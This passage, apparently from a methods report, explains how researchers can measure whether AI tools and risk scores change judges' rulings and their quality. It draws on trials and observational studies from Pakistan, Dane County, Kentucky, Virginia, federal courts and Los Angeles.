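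The size of the effect is also surprising. If a fifth of the judges produced the 6.3% increase, they must have resolved about 32% more cases on average, within ten months of starting the course and without reporting longer hours. The paper's summary table also lists a maximum of 48 for the share of treated judges, which can't exceed 1. The table may be mislabelled, but if the calculation used those values, a few extreme districts could have distorted the estimate. The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time. Output probably rose, but 6.3% is only a rough estimate of how much.

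### Quality, compression and the direction of rulings

The trial didn't directly test any of the three risks. It varied access and training rather than the tool's answers, so it can't distinguish anchoring from learning, and it provides no evidence on information asymmetry. It is most relevant to workflow compression, because judges who skipped steps could resolve more cases and might make more mistakes.

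Mehmood and colleagues used appeals to look for such mistakes. Districts had about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, and the rate fell by less than 0.2 at 20% exposure. This is weak evidence that quality did not decline. If treated judges made 10 more wrong rulings per 1,000 cases, and one in 20 of these led to an appeal, treating a fifth of the judges would raise the district's rate by 0.1, which is less than the estimate's margin of error.

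The delay before appeals could also hide a problem. If a court resolves more cases this year and the losing parties appeal next year, appeals per resolved case fall at first even if the rulings are no better. The measure also covers civil cases almost exclusively. An average district resolved 16,717 criminal cases a year but recorded only 10 criminal appeals, compared with 460 civil ones. Reversals by higher courts would be more informative, but they take years.

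The other evidence on quality comes from the submitted opinions. GPT-5-mini, a language model, compared opinions that each judge had written before and after the course. It rated the later opinion higher in 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and targeted training, and in 42% for control judges, a difference that could be due to chance. Two Pakistani lawyers also rated a sample, and their ratings matched the model's 71% of the time, about as often as they matched each other's (73%). The model's ratings therefore seem to reasonably measure how good an opinion looks, but a judge can write a clear, well-argued opinion even after leaving much of the case file unread.

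Higher output with no measured fall in quality makes severe compression less likely. We can't rule out a milder form, because the trial didn't record which documents judges read or how long they spent on each decision. If judges resolved more cases in the same hours, they must have spent less time per case.

The main results also don't show who won. Mehmood and colleagues' 2024 registry entry listed conviction rates and the win rates of plaintiffs and defendants as possible outcomes. The paper instead scores the language of opinions for bias against women and in favour of Islam, and finds no clear change. If JudgeGPT had made judges more likely to convict, or to rule for landlords over tenants, these measures might not have revealed it.

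### Dane County's risk scores

The Dane County trial randomised cases, so it can show whether AI output changed decisions. Court commissioners, whom the research papers call judges, had the Public Safety Assessment in half of initial appearances, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. The trial's cases ran from June 2017 to December 2019, according to the research organisation MDRC (2023).

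Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, using interim data that cover about 40% of the cases enrolled. Overall, judges imposed cash bail at nearly the same rate with the score (25.6% of cases) as without it (25.2%), but differences appear when the cases are divided by what the score recommended.

| | Cash bail without the score | Cash bail with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Score recommended cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
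| Score recommended a signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| All cases | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |

The score moved some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it, and these changes nearly cancelled out. Overall, judges' agreement with the recommendation rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, which chance would not easily explain. The fall in the second row could be due to chance alone, but its direction is consistent with the rise in agreement.

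The comparison assumes that a score in one case doesn't affect the next case. This is questionable because the score is a simple sum of points, and a commissioner who has seen hundreds of scores might learn to estimate them. Her decisions without the score would then resemble those with it, and the trial would understate the score's influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make the assumption more credible, and they cite evidence consistent with it from their earlier work. But this restriction doesn't stop a commissioner from learning the formula.

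### Errors that detention hides

The trial's researchers also wanted to know whether the changed decisions were better. This was hard to measure because of *selective labels*, a problem that arises when a decision determines whether anyone can find out if it was right. A mistake is visible if a judge releases a defendant who then commits a new offence, but not if the judge detains someone who would have stayed out of trouble, because nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. If only visible mistakes were counted, a court that detained everyone would appear to make none.

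In Dane County, researchers cannot observe what a defendant given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to compare errors without this information. The invented figures below show how their method works.

| Per 1,000 cases | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new offence | 140 | 130 |
| Signature bond, no new offence | 560 | 590 |
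| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 300 | 280 |

Let *N* be the number of defendants per 1,000 who would commit no new offence on a signature bond. Nobody knows *N*, but it is the same in both groups, apart from chance, because a lottery formed them. Without the score, 560 of these people got a signature bond, so *N* − 560 got cash bail unnecessarily. With the score, 590 got a signature bond, so *N* − 590 got cash bail unnecessarily, which is 30 fewer whatever *N* is. With the score, judges also gave signature bonds to 10 fewer people who went on to offend, so the score prevented 40 errors per 1,000 cases.

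The lottery identifies the change in the number of errors but not the total. In this example, *N* could be anywhere from 590 to 860, so judges without the score might have imposed between 30 and 300 unnecessary cash bails.

People may also disagree about whether an unnecessary cash bail is as bad as a missed offence. If *w* is the cost of the first relative to the second, then

change in total harm = change in released people who offend − *w* × change in released people who don't.

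With *w* = 1, this gives −10 − 30, or −40, as before.

In the real data, judges' decisions matched the score slightly more often when they were given it, but their error rate for missed court dates, new offences or new violent offences didn't change significantly. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these figures as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final results. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report, which the county received in January 2024.

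The researchers also asked what would happen if judges always followed the score. No group in the trial did this, so *N* no longer cancels out, and the researchers could calculate only a range for the difference in errors. Even so, the range showed that always following the score would lead to more unnecessary cash bail than judges impose. Llama 3, an older language model, was also harsher than the judges when given the same facts about each defendant.

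The method also requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision. If a judge told a defendant that he had been rated high risk, and this discouraged him from coming back to court, the comparison would be biased. The method counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even someone who would have paid the bail and offended anyway. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the first analysis of the trial, separates people whom detention would stop from those whom it wouldn't, but this requires stronger assumptions.

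### From assignment to use

In Dane County, a judge who was assigned a score found it in the file, but a judge given an account for an AI assistant may never open it. Because judges choose whether to use the tool, comparing those who did with those who didn't would lose the benefit of random assignment. The safest comparison is between everyone assigned to the tool and everyone not assigned to it, whether or not they used it. The difference between these groups is the *intention-to-treat* effect, which is the effect a court can expect from offering the tool.

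To estimate the effect of using the tool, the researcher can scale up this difference. Suppose judges assigned to an assistant grant 3 percentage points more motions than the control group, and that 60% of the assigned judges use AI compared with 10% of the controls, who have found a public chatbot. The lottery changed the behaviour of only 50% of judges, so if it worked entirely through them, the effect on their rulings is

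3 ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 6 percentage points.

The margin of error roughly doubles too, so 3 points give or take 2 becomes 6 points give or take 4.

The result applies to judges who use AI if they are assigned to it and not otherwise. It says nothing about the 10% who would use it anyway or the 40% who wouldn't use it in either group, and enthusiasts may respond to AI quite differently. It also depends on four assumptions:

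- The lottery was fair, and the researcher has outcomes for nearly everyone in both groups.
- Assignment changes rulings only by changing whether judges use AI. If the training alone raised the grant rate by 1 point, the effect of use would be (3 − 1) ÷ 0.50, or 4 points.
- No judge does the opposite of what the lottery intends, for example by giving up a chatbot because the court has offered an official tool she distrusts.
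- One judge's assignment doesn't affect another judge's rulings.

The researcher also has to measure use correctly in both groups. If 40% of the control judges use a chatbot but only 10% admit it, the correct calculation is 3 ÷ (0.60 − 0.40), or 15 points instead of 6.

In Pakistan, judges assigned to the targeted course logged in to JudgeGPT 56 more times on average. The estimate for those who actually used it is 72 more logins, which implies that about 78% did. This calculation is straightforward because nobody in the control group could log in. It is harder for the effect of AI in general, because the fully random comparison found a difference in frequent use of 8 points, give or take 13. The true difference could be zero, and dividing by it would give a meaningless answer.

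If most judges in a court already have a chatbot, the researcher may do better to randomise something that changes how they use it. The two Pakistani groups with accounts had the same tool, but the targeted course led to about eight times as many additional prompts. A trial could likewise give every judge the assistant and teach a random half to reach a provisional decision before asking for a draft.

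### Experimenting on litigants

In a randomised trial, chance can affect whether a person goes to jail. Two defendants with the same record might appear in the same courtroom, one with a score in the file and one without, and leave with different bail decisions. Mehmood and colleagues obtained informed consent from all the participating judges and approval from two ethics boards, but the judges' consent doesn't cover litigants, who usually can't choose another judge. Courts also owe people equal treatment in a way that a company testing software on its staff does not.

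The best defence of randomising is that many courts can't introduce a tool everywhere at once. If a court can train only half its judges this spring, it has to decide who goes first, and a lottery is at least as fair as choosing by seniority or enthusiasm. Nobody loses access they would otherwise have had. The original Pakistani design worked this way, and the 492 judges in the second group were scheduled for their course in September 2024. Refusing to randomise doesn't avoid the risk to litigants either, because a court that gives every judge an untested tool exposes all litigants to the tool's mistakes and may never find out what they were.

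This reply is convincing only if the court has good reason to adopt the tool and will change its plans if the results are bad. The second condition can easily fail. In Dane County, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that the county would print the scores for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final results arrived. A court should decide before the trial what result would stop the rollout, and give someone other than the tool's sponsors the power to stop it early.

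Staging also limits what a court can learn from a trial, because the comparison group disappears once the second group has the tool, and a wait of six or eight months is too short for most appeals to finish. A court can partly overcome this by following the cases that judges decided during the waiting period, even if the higher court rules on them years later.

If the court tells litigants that a judge used AI in their case, they may appeal more often for that reason alone, and appeals would no longer indicate the quality of the ruling. The court could instead tell everyone that a trial is under way and that AI may have been used in their case, without saying which cases used it. This treats both groups alike, and the court can still tell any litigant who asks whether AI was used in their case, as long as the researcher records who asked.

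## Comparing outcomes where courts did not randomise

Most courts will introduce AI without randomly assigning its use. A researcher who studies the effect later has only the records of ordinary cases, and must compare cases decided with AI to cases decided without it. The two groups must be ones that would have had similar outcomes if no judge had used AI.

### Judges who use AI and judges who don't

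The easiest comparison, between judges who use AI and judges who don't, is usually misleading. Suppose judges who use an AI assistant grant 52% of motions for summary judgment, while their colleagues in the same court grant 44%. Differences in the cases they hear could explain the whole gap. If every judge grants 60% of motions in routine debt cases and 20% in complex cases, and routine cases make up 80% of the users' motions but 60% of the non-users', the two groups will grant 52% and 44%.

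Researchers can correct for case type by comparing routine cases with other routine cases. Caseload is harder to correct for, because a judge with a large backlog has more reason to try an AI tool and also more reason to end cases without a trial. The hardest problem is that judges choose whether to use the tool. A judge who likes new software may also decide faster or be more confident in her reading of a file, and court records don't measure either trait.

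Comparing a judge's AI-assisted cases with the same judge's other cases removes the differences between judges, but the judge still chooses when to use AI. Judge Rodriguez uses AI to draft rulings in areas of law he knows particularly well. Those rulings would probably differ from his other rulings even if the tool had no influence on him.

### Changes in pilot courts and in other courts

*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in courts that adopted a tool with the change over the same period in courts that didn't. Suppose the courts in a pilot granted 40% of claims in the year before it and 46% in the year after, while other courts went from 41% to 43%. The estimated effect is

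(46 − 40) − (43 − 41) = 4 percentage points.

A before-and-after comparison of the pilot courts alone would credit the tool with 6 points, although courts without it also rose by 2.

The two groups can start at different levels, because the method assumes only that the pilot courts' rate would also have risen by 2 points without the tool. Economists call this the *parallel trends* assumption. Nobody can test it directly, but the researcher can check whether the two groups' rates moved together in earlier years.

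| Claims granted | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, first year of the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot courts | 36% | 38% | 40% | 46% |
| Other courts | 39% | 40% | 41% | 43% |

In these invented figures, the pilot courts were already gaining 1 point a year on the others. If that had continued, 1 of the 4 points would have appeared anyway.

Parallel trends in earlier years are reassuring, but something else, such as an election, could still have affected decisions in the pilot courts when the tool was introduced. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges seeking re-election were much more likely, just before the vote, to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. If only the pilot courts held elections during the pilot, the researcher could mistake the effect of the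 elections for an effect of the tool.

A second check uses decisions that the tool shouldn't affect. If the tool covers only civil motions, the researcher can repeat the calculation for criminal sentences in the same courts. An apparent effect there would suggest that something else had changed, although judges might also have used the time saved on civil motions to work on their criminal cases.

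The number of courts usually matters more than the number of cases. Suppose each court's grant rate typically changes by 3 percentage points from one year to the next for local reasons. With two pilot courts and two others, the margin of error is at least 6 points, even if each court decides 10,000 cases. With 20 courts in each group, the margin of error falls to about 2 points. A pilot in one courthouse can't give a convincing estimate this way unless its rulings change dramatically.

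### Cases just above and just below a cut-off

Sometimes a rule determines which cases get AI output. A court might have a tool summarise only files of 500 pages or more. A file of 490 pages and one of 510 are probably much alike, but only the longer one gets a summary. Economists call a comparison of cases just above and just below such a cutoff a *regression discontinuity* design.

Suppose judges grant 44% of motions in files of 480 to 499 pages and 49% in files of 500 to 519. The researcher first has to allow for any gradual trend. If the grant rate elsewhere in the data rises by 1 percentage point for every 20 extra pages, the summary accounts for about 4 points of the 5-point difference.

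The design assumes that nothing else changes at 500 pages and that nobody can move a case across the line. A lawyer who wants the judge to have a summary could add a few exhibits to push the file past 500 pages. To check for this, the researcher can count the files at each length. If most ten-page bands contain about 30 files, but the band just below the line contains 12 and the band just above it contains 48, someone is probably padding files. She should also compare facts on the two sides of the line that the summary can't have changed, such as the amount the plaintiff claimed. If claims suddenly become larger at 500 pages, the files on the two sides aren't comparable.

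The result applies only to cases near the cutoff. Even if a summary makes little difference to a judge with 500 pages to read, it might make a large difference to one with 5,000.

### Cases assigned to judges at random

Many courts assign new cases to judges at random. Over several hundred cases, each judge should receive about the same mix, so differences in case type are much less likely to distort a comparison between judges. The researcher can check the mix by comparing the judges' cases on facts recorded at filing, such as the type of claim and whether each side had a lawyer. She should leave out cases that were not assigned at random, for example because a judge was already hearing a related dispute.

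Assigning cases to judges at random doesn't randomise which judges use AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases, one of them from 2007, that found extreme differences between judges even though cases were randomly assigned. A judge who uses an AI assistant also differs from her colleagues in experience, politics and temperament, so a difference between her rulings and theirs can't be attributed to the assistant.

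Combining random assignment with difference-in-differences is more convincing. Suppose the judges who adopted an assistant now grant 52% of motions and their colleagues grant 45%. If the same two groups granted 50% and 45% before the assistant arrived, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points rather than 7. This assumes that without the assistant, the adopters' rulings would have changed in the same way as their colleagues' did. That is easier to believe of judges who draw cases from the same pool in the same building, but it would be false if, say, judges turned to AI because they had lost a clerk.

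Random assignment also helps in bail research, where nobody can see what detained defendants would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues that used differences in leniency between judges with randomly assigned cases. Lenient judges release some of the people whom strict judges would detain, and researchers can use the behaviour of those people to help estimate what detained defendants would have done.

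### Kentucky's recommendations on bail

Researchers have already used these designs to study risk scores, an older and simpler kind of tool than judge assistants. Kentucky is an unusually clear example. From June 2011, state law recommended that judges release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without requiring them to post money. The scores came from a checklist, and judges already had access to them. A court officer phoned the judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail and described the case, and the judge decided within a few minutes. Judges could reject the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

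The scoring method stayed the same, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could study the effect of adding a recommendation to a prediction that judges already had. The data cover about 131,000 initial bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. Defendants with high scores, who received no recommendation, were the comparison group.

Before the law, judges released 31% of the low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised this by about 15 percentage points relative to the comparison group, or roughly half. The two groups' release rates had moved together before June. But Kentucky had changed its scoring method in March, so Albright had less than three months of earlier data, a short time for judging whether trends were parallel. The same law also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright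 excluded those offences so that a change in who was arrested wouldn't look like a change in judges' decisions.

A comparison at the cut-off between moderate and high risk supports the finding. Only defendants who scored 13 or below received the recommendation. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. But above the cut-off, the officer also told the judge that the risk was "high" rather than "moderate", and the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction rose from around 40% to 60%.

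Both differences existed before the law, when the gap at the cut-off was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves about 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation. Among defendants with a score of 14, judges released 16% without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

This estimate may still be slightly too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they could previously ignore. To estimate how often judges had already been using the risk level, Albright looked at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap at that cut-off was about 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the label in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

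At the higher cut-off, the label accounted for at most the whole earlier gap of 6.5 points. If it accounted for all of that gap, its full effect would be 6.5 ÷ 0.80, or 8.1 points. Extending the label to the remaining 20% of cases would then add about 1.6 points, leaving at least 4.6 of the 6.2 points for the recommendation. This is close to Albright's conclusion that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

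Albright suggests that the recommendation worked by making judges less exposed to blame if a released defendant committed another offence. The behaviour of judges before elections fits this explanation. The recommendation probably didn't work by giving judges new information, because release without money bail also rose by about 15 points among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, and a judge hardly needs a score to see that such a person is low risk.

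But the recommendation also had the authority of the state legislature, and some judges may have wanted to do what the legislature intended. A company's software wouldn't have that authority, so the Kentucky figures may overstate how much its recommendations would influence judges.

In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Doleac report that Kentucky's reform had little or no effect on incarceration. This is consistent with Albright, because many defendants pay money bail and leave jail. Suppose the recommendation leads judges to spare 15 more defendants in every 100 from money bail, and 12 of those 15 would have paid it at once. The judges would have changed 15 decisions, but only 3 fewer people would be in jail. A study of whether a tool changed decisions should therefore measure the decisions as well as their consequences.

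Cowgill studied score thresholds in Florida, and Albright cites the work as evidence that a sudden change in a defendant's risk label affects the criminal proceedings. This suggests that labels can matter as well as recommendations, and that two defendants with almost the same score may be treated differently because their scores fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

### Fading influence and uneven overrides in Virginia

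Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the score, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones, which helps explain both findings. As with cash bail in Dane County, a study of the average sentence alone could have missed both changes.

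Judges also appeared to use the Virginia scores less as time went on. The length of a study can therefore determine its result. If a tool changes 10 decisions in 100 in its first year, 5 in its second and none in its third, the measured effect will be 10 percentage points in a one-year pilot but will average 5 in a three-year study. Researchers should report the effect separately for each quarter or year.

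Fading can also distort difference-in-differences when courts adopt a tool at different times. Suppose the tool's effect in the first court falls from 10 points to 4 over the same period in which a second court adopts it and that court's rate rises by 10. A researcher who uses the first court as the comparison will calculate an effect of 10 − (−6), or 16 points, because the first court's rate fell as the tool lost influence there. Using courts that don't yet have the tool as the comparison avoids this error.

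According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the Virginia study, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted judges' departures from the tool's recommendations. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, while black defendants received longer sentences than the recommendations alone would predict. Judges may therefore treat two defendants differently even when the tool treats them alike, whether or not particular overrides were mistakes.

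An unequal override rate doesn't prove that the tool increased inequality. Suppose a tool recommends that 100 white and 100 black defendants avoid prison, but judges imprison 30 of the white defendants and 42 of the black defendants anyway. If judges imprisoned 50 white and 70 black defendants in comparable groups of 100 before the tool, the gap has narrowed from 20 to 12. If they imprisoned 35 and 42, it has widened from 7 to 12. The researcher needs these earlier figures as well as the override rates.

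The average also hides large differences between judges. Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that Virginia judges' use of the risk assessment was "highly variable" and that their attitudes towards it were sharply divided. Stevenson and Doleac's brief for the American Constitution Society reports that judges in Kentucky and Virginia varied greatly in how closely they followed recommendations. A pilot with six judges could therefore find a large effect or none, depending on which six took part. Its report should give each judge's result, without names, alongside the average.

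### From risk scores to judge assistants

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects, based partly on a meta-analysis of 22 non-randomised studies by Viljoen and colleagues. In that meta-analysis, the odds of incarceration with a risk score were 0.63 times the odds without one, a figure called the *odds ratio*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this reduction small, but it would lower an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%.

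The quality of the studies is the better reason for caution. Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half had a serious risk of bias, and rated the strength of the evidence as low. A court that introduces a risk score often adopts other policies to reduce its jail population at the same time, and a weak study will include the effects of those policies in its estimate of the score's effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review is also selective. They did not search exhaustively, and most of their evidence comes from the United States.

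The average effect on who goes to jail is probably "at most modest", but that doesn't hold for every decision. Albright estimates a large effect, 15 points, for a recommendation that judges could reject with a couple of words. The size of the effect may depend on whether a tool only predicts or also recommends, and on who backs the recommendation.

None of these results can simply be applied to judges' AI assistants. An assistant may supply the facts, law and reasons that a judge would need to disagree with it. A judge who ignored a score because it didn't reflect her aims might also accept a draft that she had asked the assistant to write with those aims in mind. For both reasons, assistants could have a larger effect than scores, but they may not influence a judge at all if she requests a draft only after deciding the case.

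It is also harder to see when a judge rejects an assistant's suggestion. In Kentucky, the judge's decision either matched the recommendation or departed from it. But if a judge reads an AI summary and disregards half of it, the court record doesn't show it. Researchers would need the logs and saved drafts to calculate anything like an override rate.

The comparison also has to cover judges' reasons, because an assistant could change the grounds on which judges grant claims without changing the share they grant, and those grounds affect appeals and later cases. The researcher can apply difference-in-differences to reasons too. For example, lawyers who don't know which courts had the tool could read a sample of rulings from each court and year and record which of the parties' main arguments the judge addressed. If the share of arguments addressed rose from 70% to 72% in other courts but fell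 from 71% to 64% in the pilot courts, the estimated effect would be a drop of 9 percentage points.

She can also measure whether judges' decisions become more alike. Suppose that before a pilot, awards for similar injuries typically differ from the average by $20,000 in both groups of courts. If the typical difference falls to $12,000 in the pilot courts and $19,000 elsewhere, the tool may have reduced the spread by $7,000. This would be evidence of the flattening of discretion that Judge Schwartz fears, even if the average award hadn't changed.

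A study of language-model tools needs a suitable comparison group, which may be hard to find where a court has introduced AI widely. For Shenzhen, where nearly every case is probably exposed to AI, a researcher could look for Chinese cities that adopted a similar system later, but would have to show that their rulings had followed the same trend as Shenzhen's. In Fortaleza, where the Brazilian pilot measures clerks' output, she could also record case outcomes and compare them with those from offices that process rulings one at a time. She would need to check that the clerks don't choose cases for the batches by how easy they are.

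A study that starts with random assignment can still rely on the assumption of parallel trends, as the Pakistani trial did for its estimate that resolved cases rose by 6.3%.

### The rise in lawsuits without lawyers

Litigants and judges began using AI at about the same time, so a court's cases may have changed just as its judges adopted a tool. This is probably the most serious problem in comparing recent rulings with those from before ChatGPT. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about two decades, people without lawyers brought or defended around 11% of cases. The share was 11.4% in the 2023 fiscal year, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025.

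The number of these cases grew from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs, and it was concentrated in types of case where people had often represented themselves before, such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes. The share barely changed in patent and other complex cases.

The average case also had more docket entries, which include filings by the parties and orders by the court. Before AI spread, cases involving someone without a lawyer averaged 16.9 entries in their first 180 days in the 54 districts with full records. By the second quarter of 2025, they averaged 23.3. For cases in which both sides had lawyers, the average rose from 18.2 to 22.5. With more to read, a judge could issue shorter, later or more formulaic rulings even if she never used AI. Huang's study of the immigration appeals suggests that a heavier caseload can change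 outcomes too.

Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise in filings, but their conclusion calls it "technology-driven". That goes further than their design allows. Everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time, so the study had no comparison group and could only compare recent years with earlier ones.

Georgetown Law's critique offers two other explanations. The first is economic hardship, in which people fall behind on their debts, get sued and can't afford lawyers. This fits the data poorly, because the number of defendants without lawyers fell from an average of 4,650 to 3,896 while the number of plaintiffs without lawyers nearly doubled. Hardship could still have led more people to sue without a lawyer. Georgetown Law also reports that the self-represented share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, whereas Shah and Levy describe it as stable throughout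 that period. If Georgetown Law's figures are right, a recession can produce a change of nearly this size without any AI.

The second explanation is that the federal government cut back its own enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which may have left more people to bring cases themselves. That could account for some of the growth in 2025, when the number of cases rose most, but it can't explain the increase from 11.4% to 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, before the change of administration.

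Georgetown Law also criticises the use of a detector because the accuracy test Shah and Levy cite didn't include legal text. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which partly answers this criticism. The critique also wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints in the sample as written by people without lawyers. Some were written by lawyers, and Shah and Levy believe the sample contained too few by people without them. The 18% of complaints that the detector flagged in early 2026 is therefore not an estimate of how many self-represented litigants use AI.

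This dispute matters less for a study of judges than for a study of litigants. The counts of cases and docket entries don't depend on a detector, and a change in a court's cases can distort a comparison of rulings whatever its cause. Suppose plaintiffs with lawyers win 42% of the time and those without lawyers win 12%. If the share without lawyers rises from 11% to 16.8%, the overall success rate falls from 38.7% to 37.0%, even though judges treat both groups as before. A researcher who didn't separate the groups might conclude that AI had made judges less favourable to plaintiffs.

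To avoid this, she can calculate each group's success rate after the tool arrived, then combine the rates using the old shares of 89% and 11%. In the example, the result is again 38.7%, so the apparent effect disappears. She should do the same for types of case. This can't correct for differences within a group, such as longer briefs or weaker claims from people who would previously not have sued. Shah and Levy found that the outcomes of self-represented cases hadn't changed much overall. Of the cases resolved within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before the spread of AI and 63% afterwards. But this doesn't show that the claims were equally strong, since judges might have become more or less willing to dismiss them.

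Comparing pilot courts with other courts removes the problem only if their cases changed in the same way. The rise in self-represented filings was widespread but uneven. In all but six states, such filings in the 2025 fiscal year exceeded the state's highest annual count from 2005 to 2022. A court may also have adopted an AI tool because it was struggling with new filings. The researcher should therefore run difference-in-differences on the filings, using the number of cases, the share without lawyers and the docket entries per case as outcomes. If these grew faster in the pilot courts, a difference in rulings is weak evidence about the tool's effect.

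Complex cases may provide a cleaner test, because docket entries per self-represented case in those categories hardly changed, from 19.0 to 19.2. If rulings in complex cases also changed more in the pilot courts than elsewhere, the increase in simpler lawsuits is less likely to explain the change, although the lawyers in those cases may also have started using AI.

Recent pilots are also hard to evaluate because slow cases haven't finished yet. Suppose half of a court's cases take 6 months and half take 18. Cases filed several years ago took 12 months on average. Of the cases filed a year ago, only the fast ones have ended, so the finished cases average 6 months, and a tool introduced that year will seem to have halved the time to judgment. It may also seem to have changed who wins, if fast cases tend to favour one side.

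Shah and Levy solve this by giving every case the same amount of time to finish. They include only cases filed at least 180 days before the data end, and calculate the share resolved within 180 days of filing. By that measure, self-represented cases were ending about as quickly as they had before the pandemic. A researcher studying an AI tool can use the same rule, but a 180-day window covers only the cases that finish quickly. She has to wait longer to learn whether the tool affects slower cases, which are often harder.

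## Judging whether decisions became better or worse

Suppose a sound comparison finds that an AI assistant raised the share of summary judgment motions that judges grant in employment cases from 44% to 50%. Judges with the assistant may be noticing that some workers have no evidence for their claims, or they may be overlooking evidence that the workers do have. The increase would be 6 percentage points either way, so the researcher needs a separate measure of the quality of the decisions.

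Most legal questions have no agreed right answer to measure against. In the worker's age discrimination case, two good judges could award $30,000 and $60,000 for her distress without either making an error. The available measures of decision quality range from firm to contestable.

| Yardstick | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory requirements met | Whether a ruling satisfies conditions that the law lists | Covers only the more routine part of judging |
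| Citations that exist and support the point | Whether the stated legal basis is real | A wrong ruling can have perfect citations |
| Later events | Whether a prediction came true | Most rulings don't depend on a prediction |
| Reversal rate | How often a higher court finds an error in the decisions it reviews | Few losing parties appeal |
| Blind expert review | Whether experts prefer rulings made with AI or without it | Experts often disagree |
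| Agreement between judges | Whether like cases get like results | Judges can agree on a wrong answer |

### The Los Angeles default judgments

The Los Angeles study by Worledge and colleagues judges decisions against the firmest standard, a legal requirement. Before a company that has bought a debt can win by default, California law requires it to document certain facts, such as who has owned the debt and when the debtor last paid. Law students followed written guidelines to check 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They spent about 14 minutes on each case, while the court attorneys spent four. Three students checked each case independently, and the majority's answer counted as correct.

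They found that 4% of the cases had major defects that should have prevented judgment. In 10%, the amounts were inconsistent and the court should have awarded less, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first. The 4% is only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%. But the court reviews as many as 30,000 requests a year, so even 2% would mean about 600 judgments it should have refused.

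The answers treated as correct were open to some dispute. The students' agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.50 on whether the evidence supported the claimed balance of the debt. Taking the majority of three students' answers reduces mistakes but can't remove a mistake that two of them make.

The researchers then built an assistant that checks seven requirements. For each one, it retrieves the pages most likely to matter, and the language model GPT-4.1 copies out the relevant quotes and tables. A program discards any passage it can't find in the original file. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation and links to the highlighted evidence.

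To test it, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned some of them to use the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes per case. Accuracy on the average requirement was 5.3 percentage points higher with the assistant, a relative gain of 6.0%, and students took 25.9% less time. The figures below come from 204 paired reviews.

| | Students alone | Students with the assistant |
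|---|---|---|
| Rejected a case with a disqualifying defect (11 reviews) | 73% | 82% |
| Accepted a case without one (193 reviews) | 82% | 91% |
| Caught an excessive amount (18 reviews) | 61% | 94% |
| Accepted a correct amount (186 reviews) | 93% | 91% |
| Caught an error that needed correcting (44 reviews) | 86% | 89% |
| Accepted a case without one (160 reviews) | 69% | 82% |

The assistant helped students catch 9 of 11 disqualifying defects instead of 8, and wrongful rejections fell from about 35 to 17 over the same reviews. Most of this improvement would therefore have benefited debt buyers rather than debtors. The court, by contrast, rejects too few requests. In a random sample of more than 90, it had rejected none, although six had disqualifying defects.

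### When the assistant was wrong

The assistant gave a wrong recommendation in about 100 of the 1,428 requirement checks (7 requirements in each of 204 reviews). Students corrected most of these mistakes. But in a few cases per requirement, they accepted a wrong recommendation where unaided students had found the right answer. These losses were smaller than the gains from correct recommendations.

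Results for two requirements were less encouraging. Students working alone caught 13 of 19 defects in the evidence for the debtor's address, and students with the assistant caught 12, though a difference of one could easily be chance. On whether the request matched the complaint, the assistant alone was right 93% of the time but students using it were right only 91%, so they must have rejected more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

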